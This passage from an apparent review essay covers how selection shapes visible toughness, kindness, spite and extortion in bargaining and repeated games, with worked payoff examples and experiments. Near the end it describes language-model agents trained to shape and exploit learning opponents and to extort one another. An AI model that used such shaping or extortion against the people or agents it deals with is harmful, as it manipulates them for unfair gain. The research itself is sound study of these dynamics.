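A bargainer gains by being tough, whatever the other side is like, but both do worse when both are tough. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, although the bargainers don't choose to be tough. Selection stops at $10 because greater toughness loses too many deals. Against an opponent who is tough by $10, someone who is tough by $30 averages about $4.56. Once selection has made both sides tough by $10, the chance of a trade has fallen from 28 to 18 percent, and their combined gains have fallen from about $14.06 to $10.80.

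Toughness brings these gains only when it is visible. If buyers couldn't see a seller's bias, they would bid as before, and the bias would only make her turn down deals worth making. This example doesn't show how hidden obstinate types fare in general.

Rewarding agreement is an awkward remedy because it also makes toughness more valuable. Heifetz and colleagues considered an outside party that pays both sides when they reach a deal and funds the payments with a tax collected in advance. If toughness could not change, the best payment would be about $17 to each side. But with a bigger reward for agreement, selection raises the bias from $10 to about $17, and the payment then has to be about $33 each to achieve the same combined gain. Safer crashes have a similar effect in Chicken because they let obstinate drivers spread. Weaker property rights worked better in their analysis. Joint ownership,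 for instance, reduced both toughness and the misstatement of values.

Toughness has a bigger downside when the alternative to agreement is a fight. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (Little and Zeitzoff, 2017) takes the kind of model that international relations scholars use and lets selection shape how actors feel about conflict. In the model, "irrationally" tough actors get better bargains but also have more wasteful conflicts. Selection produces biases like those psychologists have observed, and these biases inevitably lead to conflict.

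Two countries dispute a territory worth 10. Each would win a war half the time, and each loses 1 by fighting, win or lose. Each can therefore expect 4 from a war, so a country that judges war by its results will accept any offer above 4. A country that doesn't mind the losses from fighting will hold out for 5, and one that mildly enjoys fighting may hold out for 5.5, which gains it an extra 1.5 from a neighbor willing to settle. If both countries hold out for 5.5, no division can satisfy them, so they fight and get an average of 4 each.

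Little and Zeitzoff's result is more pessimistic than Heifetz and Segev's, but complete softness fails to last for the same reason in both. The first individuals to become a little tougher in a soft population get better terms from everyone and rarely meet anyone like themselves. The models therefore support the worry that visible toughness spreads, but give much less support to the idea that selection always pushes it to the extreme.

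### Uncompromising is not the same as greedy

An agent that always demands 5 out of 10 and one that always demands 8 are equally unwilling to compromise, and inspection makes both commitments equally believable. But the agent that demands 8 needs others who will give in, and it earns nothing from its own kind. The agent that demands 5 earns 5 whether it meets its own kind or a responsive agent, so it can make up a whole population without anyone being worse off.

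Ellingsen's result for a pie of known size supports uncompromising agents of this second sort, since a population with a responsive majority cannot last. The result doesn't support extortion, but it doesn't favor softness either, because most agents keep the greedy out by being visibly willing to walk away with nothing.

That willingness benefits other agents, but selection rewards it poorly when greedy agents make the same demand of everyone, as Dawid and Dermietzel's do. When a greedy agent meets one that insists on half, both get nothing, whereas a responsive agent may at least collect what the greedy agent leaves.

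Inspection protects firm agents best when greedy agents use it too. Suppose greedy agents demanded 8 only from opponents who would give in, and split evenly with those who insisted on half. Firm agents would then earn 5 from them and responsive agents would earn 2, so selection would favor firmness directly. Greedy agents have a reason to be selective, because demanding 8 from everyone earns them nothing from firm opponents.

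This argument assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as half. When the pie consists of identical units and the two bargainers are interchangeable, an equal split is the only one that stands out as fair. But two populations might settle on different standards of fairness, like the two AIs in Kokotajlo's example, and each standard would be stable within its own population. If members of the two populations later met, a pair would reach a deal only if at least one of them was responsive.

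## When does selection favor visible kindness, and when visible spite?

Besides having a fixed demand, an agent may care how well its partner does, or resent its partner's success. These feelings affect what the agent does even when there is nothing to divide. A partner that can see them will take them into account, just as it would a visible demand.

### Acting on feelings, spreading by results

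To study how such preferences evolve, economists use a two-step method called the indirect evolutionary approach. First, agents meet, see each other's preferences, and reach an equilibrium in which each does what it likes best given what the other does. Selection then favors the agents with higher material earnings, such as money, food or surviving offspring. An altruist may enjoy her partner's success, but that enjoyment doesn't count as earnings. The earlier model of tough bargainers works the same way.

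Visible kindness or spite can survive selection if it changes the partner's behavior enough to make up for the earnings the agent gives up by acting on it. If the partner's behavior were fixed, no agent could earn more than one that cares only about its own earnings. But a partner that can see an agent's disposition might treat a kind or spiteful agent differently from a selfish one.

### Does my effort encourage yours?

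Our efforts are strategic complements if my doing more makes you want to do more. When two colleagues prepare a joint presentation, for example, the better one half is, the more worthwhile it is to polish the other. Our efforts are strategic substitutes if my doing more makes you want to do less. Once one housemate has scrubbed the kitchen, the other has little reason to clean it.

When efforts are complements, visible kindness can benefit the kind agent. A colleague who visibly cares about her partner works harder than self-interest alone would justify, and her partner responds by working harder too. When efforts are substitutes, the same kindness encourages the partner to slack off. A housemate who visibly doesn't mind if the other lives in a mess will clean less, and he benefits because the other cleans more.

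It doesn't matter whether the effort helps or harms the other side. Rival firms hurt each other by advertising, but their efforts are complements if each firm's campaign makes the other want to advertise more. A firm with some visible goodwill toward its rival will advertise less, its rival will then cut back too, and both will save money.

*Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) describes a general version of this result, which Alger proved with Jörgen Weibull. It applies when agents can differ only in how much weight they give to their partner's payoff, everyone can see these weights, and each pair has a single equilibrium that changes smoothly with them. A weight can then be stable only if it is positive when the two sides' efforts are complements, negative when they are substitutes, and zero when neither side's effort affects how much the other wants to do.

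Selection favors more kindness between relatives to begin with, because relatives are more likely to share a new trait. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* suggests that families may therefore have become more generous where people hunted whales together, which rewards teamwork, than where they farmed. The review offers no measurements to support this prediction of the theory.

### How much kindness or spite is stable?

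The standard model comes from Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, which appeared in a journal in 1998. Two agents choose efforts x and y. The first agent's material payoff is

x(ky + m − x)

and the second agent's is the same with x and y swapped. Here m is the basic return on effort, and k, a number between −1 and 1, measures how much the other side's effort adds to that return or takes away from it. Efforts are complements if k is positive and substitutes if it is negative. Each agent tries to maximize its own payoff plus a times the other's, where a is a visible weight. An agent with a positive weight is altruistic, and one with a negative weight is spiteful.

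An agent has found its favorite effort when a slight change would make no difference to what it cares about:

m + ky − 2x + aky = 0

Solving for x gives x = [m + k(1 + a)y]/2. So whenever the other side adds one unit of effort, this agent changes its own by k(1 + a)/2.

Now suppose everyone in the population has weight a, and a newcomer arrives with a different weight. The newcomer's partner will respond to its effort at the rate k(1 + a)/2. Allowing for this response, the effort that earns the newcomer the most satisfies

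m + ky − 2x + kx · k(1 + a)/2 = 0

If the residents already choose this effort, no newcomer can earn more than they do. The two equations differ only in their last terms, so these must be equal. The residents all choose the same effort, so x = y, and the condition becomes

a = k(1 + a)/2, or a = k/(2 − k)

With k = 0.5, the stable weight is 1/3, so agents care a third as much about their partner's payoff as about their own. With k = −0.5, the weight is −0.2, so they are mildly spiteful.

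The next table shows material payoffs for m = 10. Alger uses k = −0.5 to represent fishing in a shared lake, where each person's fishing leaves less for the other.

| | Partner is selfish | Partner has the stable weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Teamwork (k = 0.5): selfish agent** | 44.4 | 46.5 |
| **Teamwork: altruist (1/3)** | 44.6 | 46.9 |
| **Fishing (k = −0.5): selfish agent** | 16.00 | 15.58 |
| **Fishing: spiteful agent (−0.2)** | 16.07 | 15.63 |

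In teamwork, altruists earn more than selfish agents whichever type of partner they meet, and everyone's earnings rise from 44.4 to 46.9 as altruism spreads. In fishing, spiteful agents also earn more than selfish ones with either type of partner, but everyone's earnings fall from 16 to about 15.6 as spite spreads. Spite therefore creates a Prisoner's Dilemma, as visible toughness did in bargaining.

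The first altruist in a selfish population gains only 0.2, while her partner gains 2. She still does better than the average selfish agent, because almost all selfish agents are paired with each other.

Selection also limits kindness. If everyone in the teamwork example cared as much about their partner as about themselves, they would each earn 50, the most possible when both make the same effort. But a selfish newcomer would earn 51, because its partners would work hard whether or not it did. An agent this generous would also earn only 45 in the stable population, while its partner got 52.

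In this model, selection can favor stronger kindness than spite. The stable weight approaches 1 as k approaches 1, but falls only to −1/3 as k approaches −1. This asymmetry depends on the payoff function, and selection could still produce more spite than kindness if most encounters were like fishing.

The result also depends on which preferences the model allows. Bester and Güth considered only weights from 0 to 1, so selfishness was the harshest option available, and selection favored it with substitutes. Bolle and Possajennikov, in separate papers from 2000, also allowed negative weights, and selection then favored spite instead.

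Agents may not need preferences at all. In the stable fishing population, an agent that always makes an effort of 4.17 earns as much as the spiteful agents around it, without having to work out how to respond to them. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* finds that if complicated strategies are penalized, selection in a single game favors a fixed action like this. Across many different games, caring about others' payoffs can be stable again, because one preference can replace a long list of separate instructions.

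### Why almost every game rewards some visible bias

Selection can also favor visible biases other than kindness and spite. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) considered families of biases that each run from negative through zero to positive, such as from spite to altruism or from underconfidence to overconfidence. They proved that in almost every game, and for almost every such family, some amount of visible bias benefits the player who has it. So if higher earners multiply, the population will not end up consisting only of agents who maximize their own payoffs.

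The proof separates two effects of a bias. It makes an agent depart from its best reply, which lowers its payoff, and it changes what the other side does. When a fisher with weight −0.2 meets a selfish one, he makes an effort of 4.21 instead of 4. If his partner didn't react, this would lower his payoff by about 0.044. But his partner cuts back from 4 to 3.95, which raises the first fisher's payoff by about 0.111.

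If an agent is a tenth as spiteful, it loses only about a hundredth as much by acting on its spite, but it still gains about a tenth as much from the other side's response. The loss shrinks faster because a small departure from the best choice barely lowers the agent's payoff. A slight enough bias therefore benefits the agent whenever it moves the other side in a helpful direction. If it moves the other side in a harmful direction, a slight bias of the opposite kind benefits the agent instead.

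Under the theorem, selection favors neither kindness nor ruthlessness in general. Even the link between complements and kindness holds only for certain families of biases. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel also studied agents who misjudge the return on their own effort, using essentially the same payoff function as Bester and Güth. Selection made these agents overconfident whether efforts were complements or substitutes. An overconfident agent works hard in a team, as an altruist would, and overfishes a shared lake, as a spiteful agent would, but it feels neither kindness nor spite toward its partner.

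The theorem also applies to delegation. In almost every game, a player can gain by hiring a delegate whose preferences visibly differ from the player's own. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) applies the indirect evolutionary approach to AI and finds that a moral AI is valuable as a commitment device when others can observe its use.

### When newcomers can want anything

The spiteful fishers all earn less than selfish ones would. No agent with a different weight can displace them, but agents with other kinds of preferences can. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) allowed agents to have any preferences over outcomes. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023) reports their finding that only efficient outcomes can survive when agents meet at random and see each other's preferences perfectly. An outcome is efficient here if it gives everyone the most they could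 earn when all behave alike. If preferences are completely hidden, self-interested behavior is robust instead.

The fishing example shows why waste is hard to sustain. Suppose newcomers make an effort of 4.17 when they meet residents, as residents do, but only 3.33 when they meet each other. They earn 15.63 when they meet residents and 16.67 when they meet each other, so they spread. Agents indifferent to every outcome could behave like this, since any choice suits them equally well.

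No single weight on the partner's payoff produces this behavior. Two agents choose 3.33 with each other only if they care about their partner as much as about themselves, and such an agent is too generous to spiteful residents and would earn only 13.9 against them.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the same limitation. In the version used earlier, each player gets 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose an agent gives its partner's payoff half the weight of its own. It prefers to defect against a cooperator but to cooperate with a defector. A selfish partner will therefore defect and get 5, while the agent cooperates and gets 0.

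Now suppose mutual defection gives each player 2 and a lone defector gets 4. Players now gain less by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector, so cooperation is a complement. The same agent prefers to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Two such agents can get 3 each, while selfish agents get only 2. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes this kind of reciprocity, which relies on knowing how altruistic the other player is instead of on repeated encounters or reputation. An agent with unrestricted preferences could behave this way in both versions of the game by wanting to match its partner's action.

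The two general theorems are therefore compatible. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel showed that pure payoff maximization usually fails, but not what replaces it. Their argument needs a continuous range of actions, because a slight bias may not change the choice of an agent that can only cooperate or defect. Dekel and colleagues considered games with a finite list of actions and asked which outcomes could last against newcomers with any preferences. Selfish defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma does not last there either. *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, a 2020 paper, reached a similar conclusion about efficiency in a model where the ability to deceive also evolves.

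Efficiency is no longer guaranteed if agents also care about what type of agent they are dealing with. Suppose the spiteful fishers make an effort of 4.17 with their own type but 10 with anyone else. The best a newcomer can then earn from them is 6.25, so even newcomers who would otherwise have ended the overfishing die out. Punishing a newcomer greatly reduces a resident's earnings from that encounter, but hardly affects the residents' average earnings while newcomers are rare. Wang and Wu note that Herold and Kuzmics (2009) showed that types that discriminate in this way are stable when preferences are almost perfectly visible. Programs that read each other's code can easily discriminate. For example, Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

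### Threats, unequal power and leaving

These models are a better guide to everyday generosity and spite than to coercion. In the fishing example, both agents choose their efforts at the same time, and neither can punish the other afterward. A spiteful fisher is hurt by its own overfishing in every encounter, whereas an agent whose threat succeeds loses nothing by making it.

Suppose the fishers could also sink each other's boats. An agent with weight −0.2 would give up 1 to do this only if the other lost more than 5. It could believably threaten to sink a boat worth 10 if doing so meant losing 1 itself, but not to ruin both sides equally, as Parfit's threat-fulfiller would. Selection in the fishing game has no effect on how far an agent would go to carry out a threat after a refusal. Even in a game with threats, selection would have little effect on this as long as everyone gave in.

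Most of the models also put the two sides in equal positions. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) extends the approach to separate populations with different roles, and finds that the stable preferences depend on the number of populations and the exact definition of stability. Selection against waste does little for the weaker side, because it can leave an unequal division in place. If landlords always take 8 out of 10 and tenants get 2, nothing is wasted, so a new kind of landlord and a new kind of tenant could not both do better by dealing differently with each other.

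Under random pairing, agents can't look for a better partner. Wang and Wu let agents choose their partners, and an arrangement lasts only if no two agents would both gain by pairing with each other instead. Purely selfish agents can fail because they may get stuck in wasteful equilibria. Agents who care only about the pair's total earnings can fail because they are as content with 2 out of 10 as with 8, which lets others exploit them.

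Two kinds of agent avoid both problems when preferences are visible. One puts efficiency first and its own earnings second. If it gets too little, it leaves, finds another of its kind, and shares the gains equally on average. The other values only dealings with its own type, and in those it tries to maximize the pair's total earnings. This second disposition, which Wang and Wu call parochial, keeps its advantage even when preferences are hidden. Both results assume that agents lose nothing by changing partners, so they would not help Parfit's slave, who has no other partner on his island.

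## Does extortion spread when victims can punish, adapt or leave?

Strangers who meet only once cannot reciprocate, but in repeated dealings a victim can withhold cooperation, learn how best to respond, or find another partner. Researchers have mostly studied these defenses in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, long the standard model of how reciprocity sustains cooperation. But Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found simple strategies that win an unfair share of the gains by exploiting the other player's efforts to improve its own score.

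### Three times the victim's gain

Take the payoffs used earlier: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. A player's surplus is whatever it averages above 1. Press and Dyson's extorter keeps its own surplus at a fixed multiple of the other player's, whatever the other player does, and needs to remember only the last round. With a multiple of three, one such strategy looks like this:

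| Last round | Extorter's surplus minus three times the victim's | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 22/26 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 13/26 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

The middle column determines the last one. Depending on the victim's last move, an extorter that has just cooperated switches to defection with probability 4/26 or 13/26, and one that has just defected switches back with probability 7/26 or 0. Over a long game, it must switch equally often in each direction, so the middle column averages zero when each outcome is weighted by how often it occurs. The extorter's average surplus is therefore exactly three times the victim's.

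Against a victim who always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. It averages about 3.73 points per round, and the victim about 1.91. If the victim cooperates less, both scores fall, the extorter's by three times as much. But the victim can raise its own score only by raising the extorter's even more.

A victim that only tries to earn more will therefore end up giving in. Press and Dyson simulated such a victim against an extorter with a multiple of five. The victim kept making small changes to its strategy that raised its score, and in every run it ended up cooperating fully, earning 1.59 while the extorter earned 3.94. A longer memory would not have helped it. As the multiple grows, the extorter's best score approaches 4⅓ and the victim's approaches 1, the same limits as for the extortionate program in the one-round game.

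A victim who thinks the extorter might change its mind has a reason to resist, a case Press and Dyson compared to the ultimatum game. But if the extorter has fixed its strategy and won't reconsider it, resistance achieves nothing. Victims usually have to guess which kind of extorter they face, but they could find out if they were able to inspect it.

### Extorters among their own kind

When two of these extorters meet, each one's surplus must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so each extorter earns 1. Selection therefore works against extorters as they become common, just as it does against drivers who always go straight.

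The table shows how the extorter with a multiple of three does against other strategies. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its own last move after earning 3 or 5 and changes it after earning 0 or 1. The generous strategy is the extorter's opposite. If the two players average less than 3, it falls short of 3 by three times as much as the other player does.

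| Extorter meets | Extorter earns | The other earns | The other earns with its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 | 3 |
| Generous | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a large population of unconditional cooperators, extorters spread until they make up four-ninths of it, and the average payoff falls from 3 to about 2.5. A few extorters cannot spread in a generous population, because they earn 2.5 while almost everyone else earns 3. A few generous agents in a population of extorters earn 1.5, while the extorters earn 1.

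Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that this is a general pattern. They simulated a thousand populations of 100 players using strategies that enforce a fixed linear relation between the two players' scores, which can be extortionate or generous. All the populations started out extorting, and selection moved them toward generosity. When they allowed every strategy that depends only on the last round, populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as expected by chance.

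Those sturdy strategies still punish defection. For a generous strategy to be sturdy in a large population, the other player has to lose slightly more than half as much as the generous player whenever cooperation breaks down. The generous strategy in the table is too forgiving to meet this condition, because the other player loses only a third as much.

Extorters can even help cooperation evolve. In a population of defectors, an agent that plays win-stay, lose-shift alternates between cooperating and defecting, and averages 0.5 while the defectors earn 1. Extorters do as well as defectors there, so they can become common by luck. Once they are common, win-stay, lose-shift can take over because it earns 1.45 against them. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) reports that extorters help cooperation evolve in this way in reasonably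 large populations but are never the most common type.

Whether extortion survives also depends on how agents learn. In *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (2014), Szolnoki and Perc modeled agents who dealt only with their neighbors on a network. Extortion died out when agents imitated one another, but it could survive alongside four other strategies when agents switched to whatever would earn more against their current neighbors (myopic updating).

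### Small groups and one-sided victims

Extorters do better in very small groups, where earning more than one's opponent can be enough to succeed. Suppose one extorter joins two generous agents and each plays the other two. The extorter averages 2.5. Each generous agent gets 3 from the other and 1.5 from the extorter, for an average of 2.25. Selection then favors the extorter, even though it would have earned 3 by being generous too. In a group of ten with one extorter, the generous agents average 2.83, more than the extorter's 2.5. With the payoffs that Hilbe and colleagues used, extortion lost its advantage once the population had more than 10 members.

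People also become more extortionate when they are rewarded for earning more than their partners. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), pairs of students played 49 rounds. Without a bonus, they cooperated about 55 percent of the time, and many played generously. When one player in each pair could win €10 by earning at least 10 percent more than the other, cooperation fell to 35 percent, and 10 of the 18 players offered the bonus won it. Their partners often punished them by defecting, but this did not make them more cooperative. Without the bonus, their extortion would have earned them less than generous players earned. A developer that selects programs by how many opponents they beat would create much the same incentive.

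Extorters also avoid their main weakness if they can recognize each other. Suppose a selective extorter cooperates with its own kind and extorts everybody else. It earns 3 from its own kind and 2.5 from a generous agent, who gets 1.5. Once such extorters make up more than a quarter of a generous population, they earn more than the generous agents and take over. Everyone then earns 3, but only because nobody is left to extort, and a generous newcomer would earn 1.5. If the generous agents read the extorters' code and always defect against them, the threshold rises from a quarter to a half. But each agent that defects gives up 0.5 per meeting with an extorter while sharing the benefit with the other generous agents, and agents that ignore threats face the same problem.

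Selective extortion is a realistic concern. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) analyzes a tournament of 204 strategies and finds that extortionate play wins matches but often leads to mutual defection. It also finds that the top scorers extort weaker strategies but not one another.

When members of one population interact only with members of another, extorters never meet their own kind. Hilbe and colleagues considered hosts and the symbionts living inside them. Extortion by either side is usually short-lived, because an extorter whose victims have all become cooperative would gain by always defecting. When both populations evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When one evolves faster, the slower side wins because the faster side adapts to it. Faster-evolving symbionts did well at first by adjusting to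 their hosts, but the hosts eventually came to extort them and took more than 90 percent of the surplus on average.

### Making greed unprofitable

A victim can also refuse to adapt. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) identified "unbending" strategies, against which an extorter earns less the more it demands. Generous strategies like those described above are one example.

| Extorter's multiple | Extorter earns from a full cooperator | Extorter earns from the generous strategy | The generous strategy earns |
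|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a fair split) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.38 | 1.14 |

An extorter that adjusts its demand to earn as much as possible will demand more and more from the full cooperator but offer the generous strategy a fair split. If the extorter never adjusts and uses a multiple of three, the generous agent gets 1.5, when it could have got 1.91 by cooperating fully.

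People often refuse to give in to extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, two extortionate and two generous. The students did not know their opponent was a program.

The students would have earned most by cooperating in every round, whichever program they faced. But they cooperated only 34 percent of the time with the extorters, compared with 68 percent with the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extorter never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 facing a generous program. The extorters all outscored their opponents, yet the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extorters. Against the stronger extorter, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less earned about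 1.1 cents less per round, while the program earned 2.9 cents less.

The students may have been punishing unfairness, or may not have had time to learn that cooperating raised their payoffs. The second possibility does not explain why they learned to cooperate much faster with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and rewarded cooperation in a similar way. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyzes human play against similar programs and also gives reason to doubt that selfish learning fully explains how people played.

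Their resistance depended on the number of rounds and whether they knew they were facing a computer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the comparison with 256 students, varying both. With 500 rounds and a known computer, the extorter averaged 2.94 and the generous program 2.26. By the last 60 rounds the extorter was averaging 3.13, more than it would have got from constant mutual cooperation. Neither the extra rounds nor the knowledge was enough by itself to put the extorter ahead.

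This fits Press and Dyson's point that there is no use resisting an opponent that won't adjust its strategy. People may also mind unfairness less when it comes from a machine, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. If the first is right, inspection would weaken one of the main defenses against extortion, because a victim who can read a fixed rule knows that punishment won't change it.

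### A direct test of visibility

D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, tested what happens when partners can see more of a player's strategy. In their trust game, only one of the two players could profit by sometimes cheating. The other did best to cooperate as long as she expected cooperation at least a quarter of the time. Players changed partners every round.

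In one condition, the trusting player saw only what her partner had done in the previous round. In the other, she saw how often her partner had cooperated or, when players submitted simple programs, the exact probability that her partner's program would cooperate. The theory predicts extortion only in the second condition. A trusting player who sees only the last action cannot tell a partner who cooperates half the time from one who has just stopped cooperating altogether. If she overlooks a single defection, her partner may as well always defect. If she can see the overall rate, she can tolerate some defection and still punish a partner who defects more often than that.

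The results closely matched the prediction. Of the 29 potential extorters whose rate was visible, 10 averaged more than the mutual-cooperation payoff when choosing round by round, and 17 of 29 did so when submitting programs. None of those whose partners saw only the last action averaged more than that payoff. When players submitted programs, making the rate visible also reduced the share of potential extorters who always cooperated from 48 percent to 24 percent.

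This is the clearest experimental evidence that inspection can encourage extortion, but the extortion was fairly mild. The most popular program in the visible condition cooperated 75 percent of the time, though the theory allowed a rate as low as 25 percent.

### Agents that learn from each other

Press and Dyson had in mind victims that learn by trial and error. Computer scientists use the term "opponent shaping" for one learning agent deliberately steering what another learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports that LOLA, an early method from 2018, built the opponent's learning rule into the agent's own updates. Two LOLA agents could learn to play tit-for-tat, but each had to know how the other learned. A 2022 method, M-FOS, removed this requirement by having the agent learn over many games how its behavior changed its opponent.

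Garcia Segura and colleagues then tried shaping with language models, training two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to play repeated games. The ordinary learner updated after every game of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five games, so it changed more slowly than its opponent, like the hosts in the biological model. Its prompt also included a running count of past outcomes. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the shaper steered its opponent into outcomes it could exploit, and did the same in Chicken. In games where both sides gained by coordinating, however, the shaper guided its opponent toward outcomes that were better for both.

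If both sides try to shape each other's behavior, they can end up cooperating. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), agents played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, half against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. The researchers did not tell the agents whom they were facing, so to do well, an agent had to work out its opponent's strategy during the game and adapt to it.

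The team then split the process into stages. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to find the best response within a single game. A new agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it. Finally, the team trained two of these extorters against each other. Each one's attempts to extort pushed the other toward cooperation, first within games and then, as training continued, in what the agents had permanently learned. They could influence each other because both were still adapting, whereas Press and Dyson's extorters end up with a payoff of 1 each because neither can change.

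The cooperation gave way to mutual defection when Weis and colleagues gave agents the exact strategy of each fixed opponent and a label marking the other learners. The learners no longer had to adapt during the game, which removed their opportunity to pressure each other. This does not mean that reading code prevents cooperation, since the agents learned only that an opponent was another learner, not how it would decide. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates with other FairBots. But a little transparency can evidently be worse for cooperation than none if it removes the need to adapt to others and gives agents no other basis for cooperating.

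### Who can leave?

A victim who can find a better partner can leave instead of punishing. Suppose it expects 60 more rounds with the extorter who leaves it 1.91 per round, for a total of about 115. If a fair partner would give it 3 per round, it could spend 21 rounds alone, earning nothing, and still earn 117 from the other 39. If it can inspect partners before dealing with them, it need not lose those 21 rounds. After Becks and Milinski's experiment, players rated how much they would like to play with the same partner again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Generous partners received an average rating of 2.0, while those who had extorted to win a bonus reserved for them received 5.1.

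The effect reverses when only the stronger side can leave. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one student played the Prisoner's Dilemma with two others at once. In some groups, this central player could, every ten rounds, replace one partner with a fourth student, who had been sitting out and earning nothing. Of the central players with this power, 13 of 29 became extorters, compared with only 1 of 17 without it.

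Extorters there earned 27.1 cents per interaction, while central players who had the same power but did not extort earned 22.1 cents. The extorters' partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. Central players were much more likely to replace partners who cooperated half the time or less. The few partners who resisted an extorter usually soon lost their place, and many of those replaced seem to have regretted their early defiance. Still, a slight majority of central players did not exploit their position.

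Partner choice protects against extortion only if potential victims can choose their partners. An agent that controls something others cannot get elsewhere can threaten to exclude them. If there are several suppliers, buyers who can read each supplier's rule can avoid the greedy ones, which gives suppliers a reason to be visibly fair. Victims can also jointly exclude an exploiter, as coalitions do in some language-model tournaments.

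Exit and exclusion limit extortion that works by withholding cooperation much more than extortion that works by threatening injury, because someone who threatens injury may still be able to inflict it after the victim leaves. A worker can escape an employer who withholds pay by taking another job, but Parfit's slave would not escape the bomb by refusing to trade coconuts. Similarly, neighboring countries can stop trading but cannot move away.

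### Why a threat needs restraint

Schelling remarked that threats often need a promise attached, and this applies even when the victim cannot escape. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, describes the force of a threat as proportional to the coercer's chance of carrying it out if the victim defies it, minus the chance of doing so if the victim complies.

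Suppose a target would lose 3 by meeting a demand and 10 if the coercer attacked, and refusal would certainly bring an attack. If compliance guarantees safety, the target gives in, because it loses 3 instead of 10. If the coercer would attack four-fifths of compliant targets anyway, a target that complies loses 3 + 8 = 11 on average and does better to refuse. A target that expects four demands of 3 would lose 12 by meeting them all, so it also does better to refuse the first.

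According to Myerson, weak countries mainly struggle to convince others that they would fight, while powerful ones struggle to convince others that they would hold back. He adds that a coercer gains nothing by being unpredictable, since its threat is strongest when the target is sure it will be punished if it refuses and spared if it complies.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested these ideas in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, using a 2018 survey of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to islands administered by Japan. Different versions varied whether China or the United States had the stronger forces in the region, and whether China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had later pressed for more.

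Greater Chinese power made the threat more believable by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but China's promise of restraint less believable by about 0.2 points. Keeping the earlier deal made the promise about a third of a point more believable without weakening the threat, and made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist. The respondents were ordinary citizens imagining a crisis, so the effect sizes may not carry over to governments, but the directions match the theory.

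If targets can inspect a powerful coercer, it may not need a record of past restraint to convince them that complying will protect them. A target that reads the coercer's rule can check that it makes only one demand, leaves compliant targets alone and does not increase the demand later. Among coercers that others can read, those with visible limits should therefore succeed more often, and selection would favor limited over unlimited extortion. The limited demand may still be harsh, since an extorter that takes a high multiple of its victim's gain leaves the victim almost nothing.

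The victim also needs to know that the rule will stay in force. Like the extortionate program in the one-round game, Press and Dyson's extorter would earn more by always defecting once its victim cooperated, at least until the victim reacted. If the extorter's owner can replace the program whenever this becomes profitable, the victim learns little about future demands from reading the current code.

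## What if inspection is partial or can be fooled?

When bargainers can't inspect each other, they can't tell whether someone who rejects an offer is unable to accept it or is just waiting for the other side to give in. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) showed that even a small chance of meeting someone truly obstinate can turn a negotiation into a contest over who can hold out longer.

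### Pretending to be obstinate

Abreu and Gul's obstinate types always demand the same share and never settle for less. Everyone else is rational and can give in at any time. But a rational bargainer who shows any flexibility reveals that he isn't obstinate, and his opponent then has no reason to concede. So rational bargainers copy the demand of some obstinate type and stick to it for a while.

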